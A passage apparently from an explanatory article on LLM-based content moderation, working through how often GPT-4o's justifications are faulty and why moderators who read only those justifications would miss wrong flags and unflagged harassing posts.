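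A wrong flag can have a justification without hallucinations, but explanations are faulty much more often when the label is wrong. Ji and colleagues found faulty explanations for 35% of GPT-4o's correct labels and 83% of its wrong ones. At those rates, about 1,140 of the 1,890 justifications (60%) in the constructed example would be faulty, even though the classifier labels almost 99% of all posts correctly.

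A moderator who reads only the justifications would have trouble finding the 990 wrong flags, because most of the justifications for them would sound like reasons to remove the post. Reading the 1,890 flagged posts themselves is still far less work than reading all 100,000, but it would not uncover the 100 harassing posts the classifier missed, whose justifications describe them as harmless. The forum would have to check a random sample of unflagged posts to estimate how many such posts there are.
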